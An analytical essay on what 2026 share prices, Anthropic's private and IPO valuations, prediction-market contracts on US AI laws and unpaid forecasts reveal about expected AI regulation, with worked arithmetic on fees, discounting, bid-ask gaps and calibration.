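The largest fall came on 5 November, two days after the Democrats made sweeping gains in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9% and AMD 17%, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) connects the fall to the Democrats' victories, and *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connects it to voters' rejection of data centres.

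Investors knew most of the election results by the morning of 4 November, but US shares that day had their best post-midterm rally in 44 years (Gioino 2026, in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). If the election frightened investors, most of them reacted a day late. However, Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes 5 November as the second straight day of selling in AI shares. AI shares were therefore already falling on 4 November while the rest of the market rose, and that day's difference is probably a better measure of what the election meant for AI than the sell-off that followed.

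AI shares had also been falling before the election. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) describes how Alphabet lost 13% on 29 October after its search advertising slowed, and Intel lost 29% the next day after a weak forecast. The Nasdaq had dropped by more than 500 points on four other days since mid-October. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending alongside the Democrats' win. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose to a record, and the company's shares fell 12%. A company that already owns data centres might gain if governments stopped others from building them, so CoreWeave's fall suggests that investors were worried about its debts, or about the expansion it needs to repay them.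 EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that coverage of the day did not establish that the election was the only cause.

By the same arithmetic as in September, a 9% fall in Nvidia's shares implies a rise of 60 percentage points in the probability of a restriction that costs it 15% of its value, or 30 points for one that costs it 30%. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028 in the United States. If Nvidia lost 30% of one year's profit as a result, and its shares were worth 20 times yearly profit, their value would fall by only 1.5%. Policy alone could explain a 9% fall only if investors expected restrictions to last for many years.

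Abnormal returns are little help here. With a β of 1.8, the S&P 500's 4.4% loss accounts for 7.9 points of Nvidia's 9% fall, leaving an abnormal return of −1.1%, less than half the size of September's. That doesn't mean investors learned less about AI in November, because AI companies make up so much of the index that bad news about them lowers the whole market. Subtracting the market's return therefore removes much of the effect a researcher wants to measure. Comparing Nvidia with companies that have little to do with AI would avoid some of this problem.

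Even a clean measurement would concern a different policy, local limits on data-centre construction. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist quoted in Ya Libnan, stressed the Democrats' new governorships and a slower data-centre buildout. Opponents seek these limits largely because of electricity bills and pollution, so the limits are little evidence of whether governments will restrict the development of dangerous models.

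### Amodei's outline and the audit deadline

Later in November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a law for the leading laboratories. It would let the government block risky training and make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such a wait delayed all of a chip company's profits by 90 days, and investors required a return of 9% a year, the company would lose about 2% of its value. If the essay raised the chance of such a law by 10 percentage points, the share price would fall by 0.2%, too little to notice among daily swings of 2.5 percentage points. A wait before every new generation of models would reduce the company's value by more, but investors had known since September that Amodei wanted a slower pace, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture.

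On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Much of this was already known, because it put the September Accord into practice. The measures were also cheap. If a company worth $3 trillion spent $100 million a year on them, and investors valued that expense at 20 times the yearly cost, its share price would fall by less than 0.1%. AI shares fell again the next day, and a researcher who used a three-day window around the announcement would count that fall as a reaction to the audits.

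## Prices of shares in private AI companies

When chip shares fell on 14 September, there was no public share price for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the slowdown, or for OpenAI. Both have as much to lose from a strict AI law as almost any company. People had been trading shares in both privately, however, on the secondary market, where existing holders sell shares in unlisted companies. OpenAI remains private, but Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its private prices can be compared with a public one.

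### How a private share gets its price

An engineer who is paid partly in shares of a private AI company can't sell them on an exchange, so a broker looks for a buyer and the two sides negotiate. The company may also have to approve the sale. Anthropic, for example, had the right to approve or refuse transfers of its private shares (Dina, 2026, *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*). An investor who can't buy shares directly may instead buy into a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold a block of them. The investor then owns part of the vehicle, not the shares.

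Each intermediary takes a fee, so the buyer pays more than the seller receives. Suppose a buyer puts $1 million into a vehicle. Its manager keeps 5% and passes $950,000 to a second vehicle that has access to the shares. The second manager also keeps 5%, leaving $902,500, and a broker takes 3% of that from the seller, who ends up with about $875,000. If the buyer's price values the company at $1.2 trillion, the seller's price values it at $1.05 trillion, and a newspaper could report either figure. Many managers also keep a share of any profit, which raises the buyer's real price further.

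These invented fees are close to real ones. *Anthropic Isn't Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup* (Lasmarias, 2026) reports that the broker JonesTrading was offering up to $500 million of the shares its clients expected to receive in Anthropic's listing, for 3% to 5% above the eventual offer price. Another seller, offering a stake held through an investment vehicle, wanted a price that valued the company at $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion, plus a fee.

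The valuation is the share price in a few trades multiplied by the total number of shares. At $1.2 trillion, a $12 million trade involves 0.001% of the company, and the valuation is based on the assumption that the rest would sell at the same price.

Pessimists have almost no influence on that price. To sell short, they would have to borrow shares, and hardly anyone can lend them when the company controls transfers, so pessimists can only decline to buy. For example, 100 investors might each want one block of shares, with estimates of the company's value spread evenly from $500 billion to $1.5 trillion. If holders offer 50 blocks, the price settles at around $1 trillion, the average estimate. If they offer only 30, it settles at around $1.2 trillion, although nobody's estimate has changed.

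### The summer of 2026

In July, secondary trades implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and about $908 billion for OpenAI, as reported by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*. Anthropic's implied value had risen 550% in a year, and brokers said there were almost no sellers. It was 24% above the $965 billion valuation at which Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May. OpenAI's was only about 7% above the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, a figure from NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*.

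Two months of fast growth, scarcity and fees could each explain some of Anthropic's 24%. The May price is better evidence of what large investors believed, because they invested far more money at that price and could negotiate with the company. It still needs careful interpretation, because investors in such rounds usually get preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary ones if the company does badly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* also lists a $50.5 billion increase in the value of Amazon's Anthropic stake in the second quarter, but this adds little independent evidence, because companies usually base such revaluations on the latest funding round.

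Situational Awareness, an investment fund run by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lost roughly $30 billion in July. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that human-level AI by 2027 was plausible. On Wednesday 29 July, the fund offered its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount, with a 12-hour deadline. Because Anthropic had to approve any transfer, the fund could approach only firms that already held the shares, including Sequoia and Greenoaks. David Mann, whose family office also got a call, concluded that Aschenbrenner needed the money.

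The sale valued Anthropic at about $960 billion, almost exactly its May valuation, if the discount was from the July price, or at $772 billion if it was from the May price. Either way, the sale is not evidence that anyone had become gloomier about AI, because the seller was among the most optimistic investors in the world and the buyers knew he had no time to look for a better offer. It closely fits the limits to arbitrage that Shleifer and Vishny described, in which a trader has to sell just when the price is low.

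The July price was probably higher than the average investor's estimate of Anthropic's value, because sellers were scarce, and the forced-sale price was probably lower. That estimate might have been anywhere between the two prices, a range too wide to detect the effect of most policy news.

### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic faced a large policy shock while its shares were private. In February 2026, after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude, according to *AI, at a Crossroads*. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September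 a divided appeals court in Washington let the designation stand, and Anthropic wants the full court to rehear the case.

The secondary market valued Anthropic at about $185 billion in July 2025 (the July 2026 figure divided by 6.5) and at about $1 trillion in April 2026. That is an average rise of 21% a month over a period that includes the designation. If the news had reduced the company's value by 10%, growth at that pace would have made up the loss in a little over two weeks. The rise shows that buyers of the shares did not think the designation had ruined Anthropic, but it can't show whether the designation lowered the company's value by 10% or not at all.

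Both court rulings came between the forced sale in July and the vehicle offered in November at $1.4 trillion or more. These deals were too far apart in time, and too different, to show how the rulings affected the price. The effect should have been small anyway. If winning in court was worth 10% of Anthropic's value and investors had put the chance of winning at 60%, the August victory would have raised the price by about 4%. Fees alone can make two quotes differ by more than that. To detect a change that small, a researcher would need prices from the same broker, for the same kind of deal, a few days before and after the ruling.

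Bad news may also stop trades without lowering the quoted price. A shareholder who dislikes the bids after the company loses in court can keep her shares, and the quoted price remains that of the last trade.

The government intervened again in June with the export-control order that led Anthropic to cut off its Fable model. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought investors should have seen it coming. He expected the government and Anthropic to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. By 10 July the secondary price was 20% higher than in April. Investors who shared Linthicum's view would have had little reason to mark the shares down, but a shortage of sellers could also explain the rise.

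### What the prospectus reveals

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The risk factors section, which describes what could hurt shareholders, fills 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models did no harm. It also warns that its views on safety could attract political backlash and "disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Other warnings are that the Pentagon dispute could damage its reputation however the case ends, and that regulators responding to local opposition could impose new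 charges on data centres.

Others concern catastrophe. Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also describes a warning that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended. (In September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had drafted a mock version, in which the company could not guarantee that its products would not bring about the collapse of civilisation.)

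These warnings contain no probabilities or cost estimates, so investors can't factor them into a price. A company risks very little by listing a remote danger, but it can be sued for leaving out something that later hurts shareholders. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so it would have been hard for Anthropic's lawyers to leave out that risk. The length of a risk section is also a poor guide to danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

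A risk factor also describes harm only as it affects shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Investors may not have wanted more. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* preferred to treat rogue AI as an operational risk, which affects shareholders through lawsuits and tighter regulation.

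The facts in the prospectus are more useful for interpreting a share price. Anthropic has committed to about $750 billion of computing, and some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. If a law cut demand for Claude, Anthropic would still have to pay the cloud companies those minimums. A binding slowdown should therefore reduce Anthropic's value by a larger percentage than its suppliers', so the same rise in the probability of a slowdown should move its shares more than theirs.

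Anthropic could also slow down by choice. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, with no financial interest in the company, that can elect most of the board, and a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Outside shareholders could do little to stop the trust and the founders from giving up profit for safety. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would pace its development only if the whole industry did. Investors who read it the same way would expect a costly slowdown mainly from a law or an industry agreement.

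### From private to public prices

According to Anthropic (2026), its shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, among them Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. They sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so they may have been paying partly for a good relationship with a customer.

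The offer price was above the range investors had expected, and AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026), published the next day, gives a lower value even though the share price had risen to $97. The two valuations imply about 18.1 billion and 13.4 billion shares, respectively. The larger number probably includes shares that employees and lenders have yet to receive. Some of Anthropic's debt converts into shares, and Mowshowitz attributes the company's $80 billion loss in the first half of the year to that debt, which became more expensive as the share price rose.

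| Date | Share price | Value with 18.1 billion shares | Value with 13.4 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $1.50 trillion | $1.11 trillion |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | $1.75 trillion | $1.30 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.48 trillion | $1.10 trillion |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $1.66 trillion | $1.23 trillion |

Whether the July price looks too high or too low depends on the share count. Excluding the roughly $118 billion in new cash from the sale, which Anthropic did not have in July, the offer valued the company at about $1.38 trillion using the larger count, 15% more than the July trades. Using the smaller count, the figure is about $995 billion, 17% less. Anthropic's revenue also grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, so even a 15% gain would not prove that the July price was too low.

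The share price swung widely in the first weeks of trading. On the first day the shares opened at $111.50, rose as high as $114.99 and closed at just over $97 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed below the offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Someone who had paid between $85.49 and $87.15 a share, including JonesTrading's fee, had a sizeable gain at the first day's close and a loss three trading days later.

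Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that the cause of that fall was unclear and that almost 500,000 options contracts changed hands by noon. Pessimists could now bet against the company. An analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called the drop "the real price discovery". That is partly right, but scarcity may still be holding the price up, because the public offering covered only about 6% of the company and early holders usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell.

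Publicly traded shares at least have a price on the day of the news. On 4 December, the day after the White House set its deadline for outside audits, Anthropic's shares rose by 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), while other AI shares fell. If relief about regulation explained the rise, and a strict law would cost Anthropic 30% of its value, the chance of such a law would have had to drop by about a third overnight. A few audits that the company had already agreed to can't have caused so large a drop. If the full appeals court takes up the Pentagon case, researchers will be able to see how the share price responds to the decision, but an effect of 4% will be hard to detect when the price can move 11% in a day.

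## Prediction markets on AI laws

A prediction contract on an AI law pays $1 if the law passes by a set date and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 13 cents suggests a chance of about 13%. A share price is harder to interpret because it combines that chance with the damage the law would do to the company. For most AI laws, the contract price also needs little correction for risk. These contracts should be the most direct market evidence of what people expect governments to do about AI, but hardly anyone trades them.

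### How orders set the price

Most prediction-market trading takes place on Polymarket and Kalshi. *Prediction Markets*, from the US National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), puts their combined trading in 2025 at about $44 billion.

Traders create the contracts in pairs. If one person offers 13 cents for a "yes" contract and another offers 87 cents for a "no" contract on the same event, the platform matches them, holds the $1 until the outcome is known and then pays it to the winner. Either trader can sell their contract earlier. An offer that nobody accepts stays on a list of open orders. The highest price anyone will pay for "yes" is the bid, and the lowest price at which anyone will sell it is the ask. If the list is short, a small purchase uses up the cheapest offers, and the price jumps.

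Even with many traders, the price can differ from their average belief. Suppose each trader stakes $100 on whichever side they think is underpriced. At 13 cents, each "yes" buyer gets 100/0.13 contracts and each "no" buyer gets 100/0.87. The two totals must match, so 13% of the traders must think the chance is above 13%. Their average belief could then be anywhere from 2% to 24%. The economist Charles Manski published this result in 2006. The price ends up closer to the average if traders bet more when they think it is further off.

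### Prices with almost no trading

The main contract on US law is Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which opened in November 2025 and expires on 31 December 2026. Kalshi has a similar contract on any law regulating AI by 1 January 2027. The table shows some of their prices in the spring of 2026.

| Date | Platform | Price of "yes" | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Kalshi | 32 cents | |
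| 14 May | Polymarket | 28 cents | $98,173 since opening |
| 18 May | Polymarket | 30 cents | none that day |
| 30 May | Polymarket | 13 cents | about $99,000 since opening |
| 3 June | Polymarket | 9 cents | about $99,000 since opening |
| 3 June | Kalshi | 17 cents | $31 that day, $7,100 since opening |
| 11 June | Polymarket | 35 cents | $14 that day |

On Polymarket, the price fell by more than half between 14 and 30 May, while the total traded grew by only about $1,000. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) interpreted the price of 13 cents as a sign that bettors saw little prospect of meaningful federal regulation. The same reasoning would have implied more than twice that chance two weeks earlier and nearly three times that chance two weeks later. No event in Congress explains swings that large, but a single person spending a few hundred dollars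 could have caused them.

The 35-cent price on 11 June is only the midpoint between the bid of 20 cents and the ask of 50 cents listed in CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* Anyone who thought the chance was between 20% and 50% had no reason to accept either offer. Open orders were worth $782. A trader confident that the chance was only 5% could have bought "no" at 80 cents and expected to make about 19%, but on $782 that is less than $150, which is little incentive to read several AI bills.

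Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* counted 597 traders and 1,678 transactions by then, with an average trade of about $57. Kalshi's AI contract is smaller still. *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the platform had taken more than $1.4 billion in trades on the midterms by election day in November, nearly 200,000 times what its AI contract had attracted by June.

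### What counts as regulating AI

A price also depends on the rules for settling the contract. Polymarket's contract pays "yes" only if the president signs a bill that forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits how developers train them, prevents their use for certain purposes, or requires human oversight of their operation.

Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* contract covers only products that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It counts limits on their creation, training and use, but not a requirement for human oversight. It also counts restrictions on exporting AI software and on Americans' use of foreign models, which Polymarket's rules don't mention. A law about self-driving cars might therefore settle Polymarket's contract as "yes" and Kalshi's as "no", and a law about selling chatbots abroad might do the opposite.

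Neither list includes the type of law that American states have been passing. If Congress passed the text of California's SB 53, most people would call it an AI safety law, but both contracts could resolve "no" because the text forbids nothing, limits no training and requires no human oversight. Polymarket's contract could resolve "yes" if the annual defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December, included one clause requiring a human to approve some military use of AI. A trader who thinks this likely may pay 30 cents without expecting any regulation of the AI laboratories.

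In 2025, Kalshi had to apply such rules to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, Robinhood's page for a contract the brokerage offered its customers, explains that the act did not trigger a payout because it regulates the publication of the images, not the creation, training, use or export of language models. A ban on using language models to create the images would have counted.

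The two platforms also decide outcomes differently. Kalshi's staff settle its contract using the Library of Congress's record of bills that have become law. Polymarket relies on official federal sources but also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. Its approved users propose the outcome, and if someone disputes it, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA can vote on it. The law firm Steptoe warns that when a lot of money depends on an undefined term, the losing side has a strong incentive to complain to regulators or go to court.

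The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts without selling contracts, worded its 2025 question more broadly and also counted laws that authorise regulation of AI systems or their development. A bill that gives an agency the power to block dangerous models would clearly have met RAND's definition. It is debatable whether such a bill "forbids" the release of specific models, as Polymarket requires, until the agency blocks one.

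### The moratorium contract at 93 cents

In May 2026, when Polymarket traders put the chance of an AI safety law at 13% to 30%, another of its contracts stood at 93 cents. It would pay if a moratorium on AI data centres passed before 2027. MEXC's *Polymarket traders bet 13% on US AI safety bill by 2027*, an article reposted by a cryptocurrency exchange, concluded that bettors expected Washington to act on AI's energy use far more readily than on safety. (The article also gave the safety contract's deadline as the end of 2027, a year too late.)

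Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* (2025) covers a law suspending approvals for new AI data centres "anywhere in the United States", so federal action is not required. A moratorium on all data centres also qualifies. Counties and towns had already passed such measures. Baltimore County's council voted unanimously on 2 February to pause permits for up to the rest of the year (S&P Global, 2026). The town of Lysander, near Syracuse in New York, approved a six-month moratorium on 7 May, according to the Rockefeller Institute. More than 100 places had pauses of some kind, according to a commentary on Polymarket's page.

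If local measures count, the event had already happened by the time the contract reached 93 cents, and the remaining doubt was about the wording. The phrase "anywhere in the United States" could also describe a law that stops construction across the whole country, which would make the contract very unlikely to pay out. The contract is settled mainly on official information from the US government, which has no particular reason to record what a town board in New York decides. After allowing for the cost of waiting until December, 93 cents corresponds to a chance of about 95%, and most of that must be confidence that local measures count.

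Even if both contracts are priced sensibly, they don't support the comparison between energy and safety. One depends on whether any of thousands of local governments will pause construction, and the other on whether Congress and the president will agree on a restriction. A fair comparison would require a contract on a federal moratorium or one on state and local AI safety laws.

### The autumn's news and a December deadline

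Congress had little time to act on the calls for a slowdown in September. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying. Semafor described a consensus forming behind the scenes around a bipartisan Senate bill. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed a new federal agency and criminal penalties for companies.

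Any of these could matter a great deal for AI companies without moving the price of a contract that expires on 31 December. The Democrats' victory in November is the clearest case, because the new Congress meets in January 2027, after both contracts have expired. The result could affect them only through what the old Congress did in its last weeks. Even a perfectly accurate price for the December contract would not have shown how much the September news raised the probability investors gave to a binding slowdown in later years.

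The White House Accord could not settle either contract because it was not a law. On 18 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Pushes Draft AI Safety Bill That Would Let Government Block Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft under which the government could block models that risk more than $1 billion in damage. The draft made a law with real restrictions easier to imagine, but Congress would have had to pass it within about ten weeks, a period that included an election.

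A deadline also lowers the price as time passes and nothing happens. Suppose traders always see a 2% chance each month that a qualifying law is signed. With seven months left, the contract should cost 1 − 0.98^7, or 13 cents, the price on 30 May. It should fall to 6 cents by the end of September and to less than 2 cents by 5 December, even though traders' estimate of the monthly chance hasn't changed. If the price were still 13 cents at the end of September, that estimate would have more than doubled. Anyone comparing the contract's price with news has to allow for this decline, which doesn't affect share prices.

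Polymarket also offered a contract on whether Anthropic would pause AI training in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that price on 10 October and called it far too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore, since the traders had real money at risk. But the weight the price deserves depends on how much money was at risk and how the contract defined a pause. A week's break in training one model would cost chipmakers almost nothing. If traders were betting on a long halt by one of the largest buyers of computing power, stock investors evidently disagreed, because the Nasdaq had closed at a record four days earlier.

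### The cost of waiting

A trader who bought "no" at 87 cents on 30 May had to leave that money with Polymarket for seven months. In a safe account at 4% a year, it would have grown to about 89 cents, so "no" was worth buying only if the chance of a law was below 11%. Buying "yes" at 13 cents required a chance of just over 13%. Traders whose estimates fell between these figures had no financial reason to buy either contract.

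The gap is small over seven months but grows with time. Let p be the true chance of the event, r the interest rate and T the number of years until the contract expires. A "no" contract is worth (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T today, so the price of "yes" can rise to

1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T

before anyone who knows the true chance can profit from pushing it down. The table shows this limit for an event with a true chance of 2%, when safe money earns 4%.

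| Time until the contract expires | Highest price of "yes" that nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 cents |
| 1 year | 6 cents |
| 3 years | 13 cents |
| 5 years | 19 cents |
| 10 years | 34 cents |

Enthusiasts could keep a five-year contract on a very unlikely AI law at 19 cents, nearly ten times the true chance. The price could be much lower, because the formula gives only an upper limit. A price of 10 or 15 cents on a long-dated contract about a dramatic AI event is therefore no evidence that informed people think the event is that likely.

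The effect shrinks if the platform pays interest on money tied up in contracts. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, and Polymarket has paid it on some long-dated contracts. If the platform pays 3% on the purchase price and safe investments elsewhere earn 4%, the limit for the five-year contract falls from 19 cents to about 7. If it pays the full 4%, the limit is 2 cents, which matches the true chance. Platforms can change their rates at any time, so a researcher needs to know the interest paid at the time before interpreting a low price.

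For the AI-law contracts, waiting was a smaller problem than the gap between bid and ask. Waiting accounted for two cents on 30 May, while the gap was 30 cents on 11 June.

### How accurate the prices are

Prices are well calibrated if, for example, contracts that cost 13 cents pay out about 13% of the time. One AI law isn't enough to check this, since it either passes or doesn't. Researchers need thousands of contracts, and most of those are about topics other than AI laws.

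The economists Bürgi, Deng and Whelan studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in *Makers and Takers* (2025). Prices became more accurate as the closing date approached, but cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average. Bettors on horse races also overpay for outsiders, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Most Kalshi contracts last for days or weeks, so the delay before payout can't explain much of the bias.

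If the same bias applied to Polymarket's AI contract on 3 June, when "yes" cost 9 cents, the true chance was below 4%. It may well not have applied, because the Kalshi figures are averaged over contracts that attract far more interest. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. One Polymarket contract on how often Elon Musk would post on social media in a week had attracted $686,000, about seven times as much as the AI-law contract drew in its first seven months. Good calibration in football betting shows that prediction markets work when many people with relevant knowledge take part, and the AI-law contracts lack those people.

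Comparing prices across platforms is another way to test their accuracy. On 3 June, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* listed Polymarket's contract at 9%, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* listed Kalshi's at 17%. A trader who could buy "yes" on Polymarket for 9 cents and "no" on Kalshi for 83 would spend 92 cents and collect $1 if both platforms settled the same way, a return of almost 9% in seven months.

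But the contracts don't cover the same laws. If a law only restricted exports of AI software, Kalshi's contract would settle as "yes" and Polymarket's as "no", and the trader would lose all 92 cents. An 8% chance of such a law would wipe out the expected profit. The gap could reflect this difference in wording, or the listed prices may have been halfway points, like the 35 cents on 11 June, at which nobody could trade. Only $31 changed hands on Kalshi that day, which makes it hard to tell and gave traders little reason to find out.

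AI forecasters may make prices more accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of a start-up describes an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Its money grew almost fivefold every month on average, which requires either many wrong prices or extraordinary luck. The founder also has a product to sell, and people whose AIs lost money are less likely to publicize it. An AI that reads every bill in Congress costs little to run, so it could profitably correct prices in markets too small to be worth a lawyer's time, though its profits would be limited to what other people had staked.

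### Insiders and the 2026 rules

Some people know the outcome of a contract before its price reflects it. Congressional aides know whether a bill has the votes, and employees of AI companies know when a model will come out. Trading by such people may explain why the contract on GPT-5's release date, which Björkegren described, moved early. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Fortune reported that a political candidate who had traded on her own race was suspended.

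Insiders' trades make a price more accurate in the short run, but they also make other traders warier. A person who offers to sell "yes" at 20 cents will mostly find buyers when someone knows that the bill is about to pass, so she asks for more or stays away. This may partly explain the wide gap between bid and ask on the AI-law contract, though lack of interest explains it just as well. An aide with advance knowledge of a bill could have made only about $800 at most by buying every contract on offer at 50 cents on 11 June.

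Kalshi doesn't let anyone hold more than $25,000 in a contract like this one. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, which reproduces the contract's rules, lists two groups who may not trade. The first is anyone with important nonpublic information, and the second is employees of the agency whose records settle the contract, in this case the Library of Congress. Only the first ban covers an aide to the senator who wrote the bill, and it is much harder to enforce because the platform would have to find out what the aide knew.

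Kalshi and Polymarket both tightened their rules in March 2026, on the day two senators announced a bill that could have severely restricted the industry. According to Fortune, Kalshi said it would bar political candidates from trading on their own campaigns and people in college and professional sports from trading on their sport. Polymarket prohibited trading by people who might have confidential information about an event or could influence it. Taken literally, Polymarket's rule bars Anthropic's managers from trading on whether Anthropic will pause training, which excludes the people whose trades would have made the market's 40% figure informative.

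Federal enforcement is unsettled. Miller says the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, has begun using AI tools to look for misconduct on Polymarket. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes doubts about whether the commission has authority over some of these markets, since states have traditionally regulated gambling.

### Forecasts without money

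Unpaid forecasts avoid several of these problems. On Metaculus, people enter a probability, so nobody ties up money for months and there is no gap between buying and selling prices. The Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had a forecast of 21% from 820 people on 26 July 2026, more people than had traded the Polymarket contract by June.

The 21% forecast is not directly comparable with the contract prices because it also counts an executive order, which a president can issue quickly. Forecasters on the page gave the possibility of a watered-down order as one reason for a lower probability. If the definitions of AI safety were otherwise the same, the chance of a statute alone could be at most 21%, well below the 35 cents shown for Polymarket's contract in June. Manifold, where people bet play money, also had *Will the US enact AI regulation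 for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* at 35%. That market covers rules for only the most capable models but counts binding rules from federal agencies as well as laws.

Many Metaculus forecasters may not update their forecasts when the news changes, and real-money markets should have an advantage where enough money is at stake. On AI laws, $14 a day is too little, so the Metaculus figure is probably the better guide to what informed people thought in the summer of 2026, because it did not depend on whether one person chose to spend a few hundred dollars that week.

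For some AI risks, unpaid forecasts may soon be the only ones available in the United States. On 19 November 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would bar contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and an individual's death (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*). The House had not yet voted on it. The bill would not affect contracts on AI laws, but it would ban a contract on whether terrorists will use AI in an attack, even though most people would survive such an attack and the winners could collect.

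## How well markets have priced rare disasters

Hardly anyone trades the contracts on AI laws, but investors trade options on share indexes in huge volumes, and many of these options pay out in a crash whatever its cause. The prices of these options, and of insurance against accidents, should reflect how much people fear a tail risk, meaning a very unlikely and very large loss. How far to trust such prices depends partly on how markets behaved before earlier disasters, from the First World War to Covid.

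### Reading a crash from option prices

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, on a later date. Puts on a share index pay in cash, so a put with a strike of 800 pays $100 if the index ends at 700 and nothing if it ends at 800 or higher. In 1978 the economists Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed how to use the prices of options with different strikes to work out what investors will pay for a dollar they receive only if the index ends at a particular level. According to *Stock Market Insurance Prices*, their result made it possible to apply an older theory in which every possible future has its own price.

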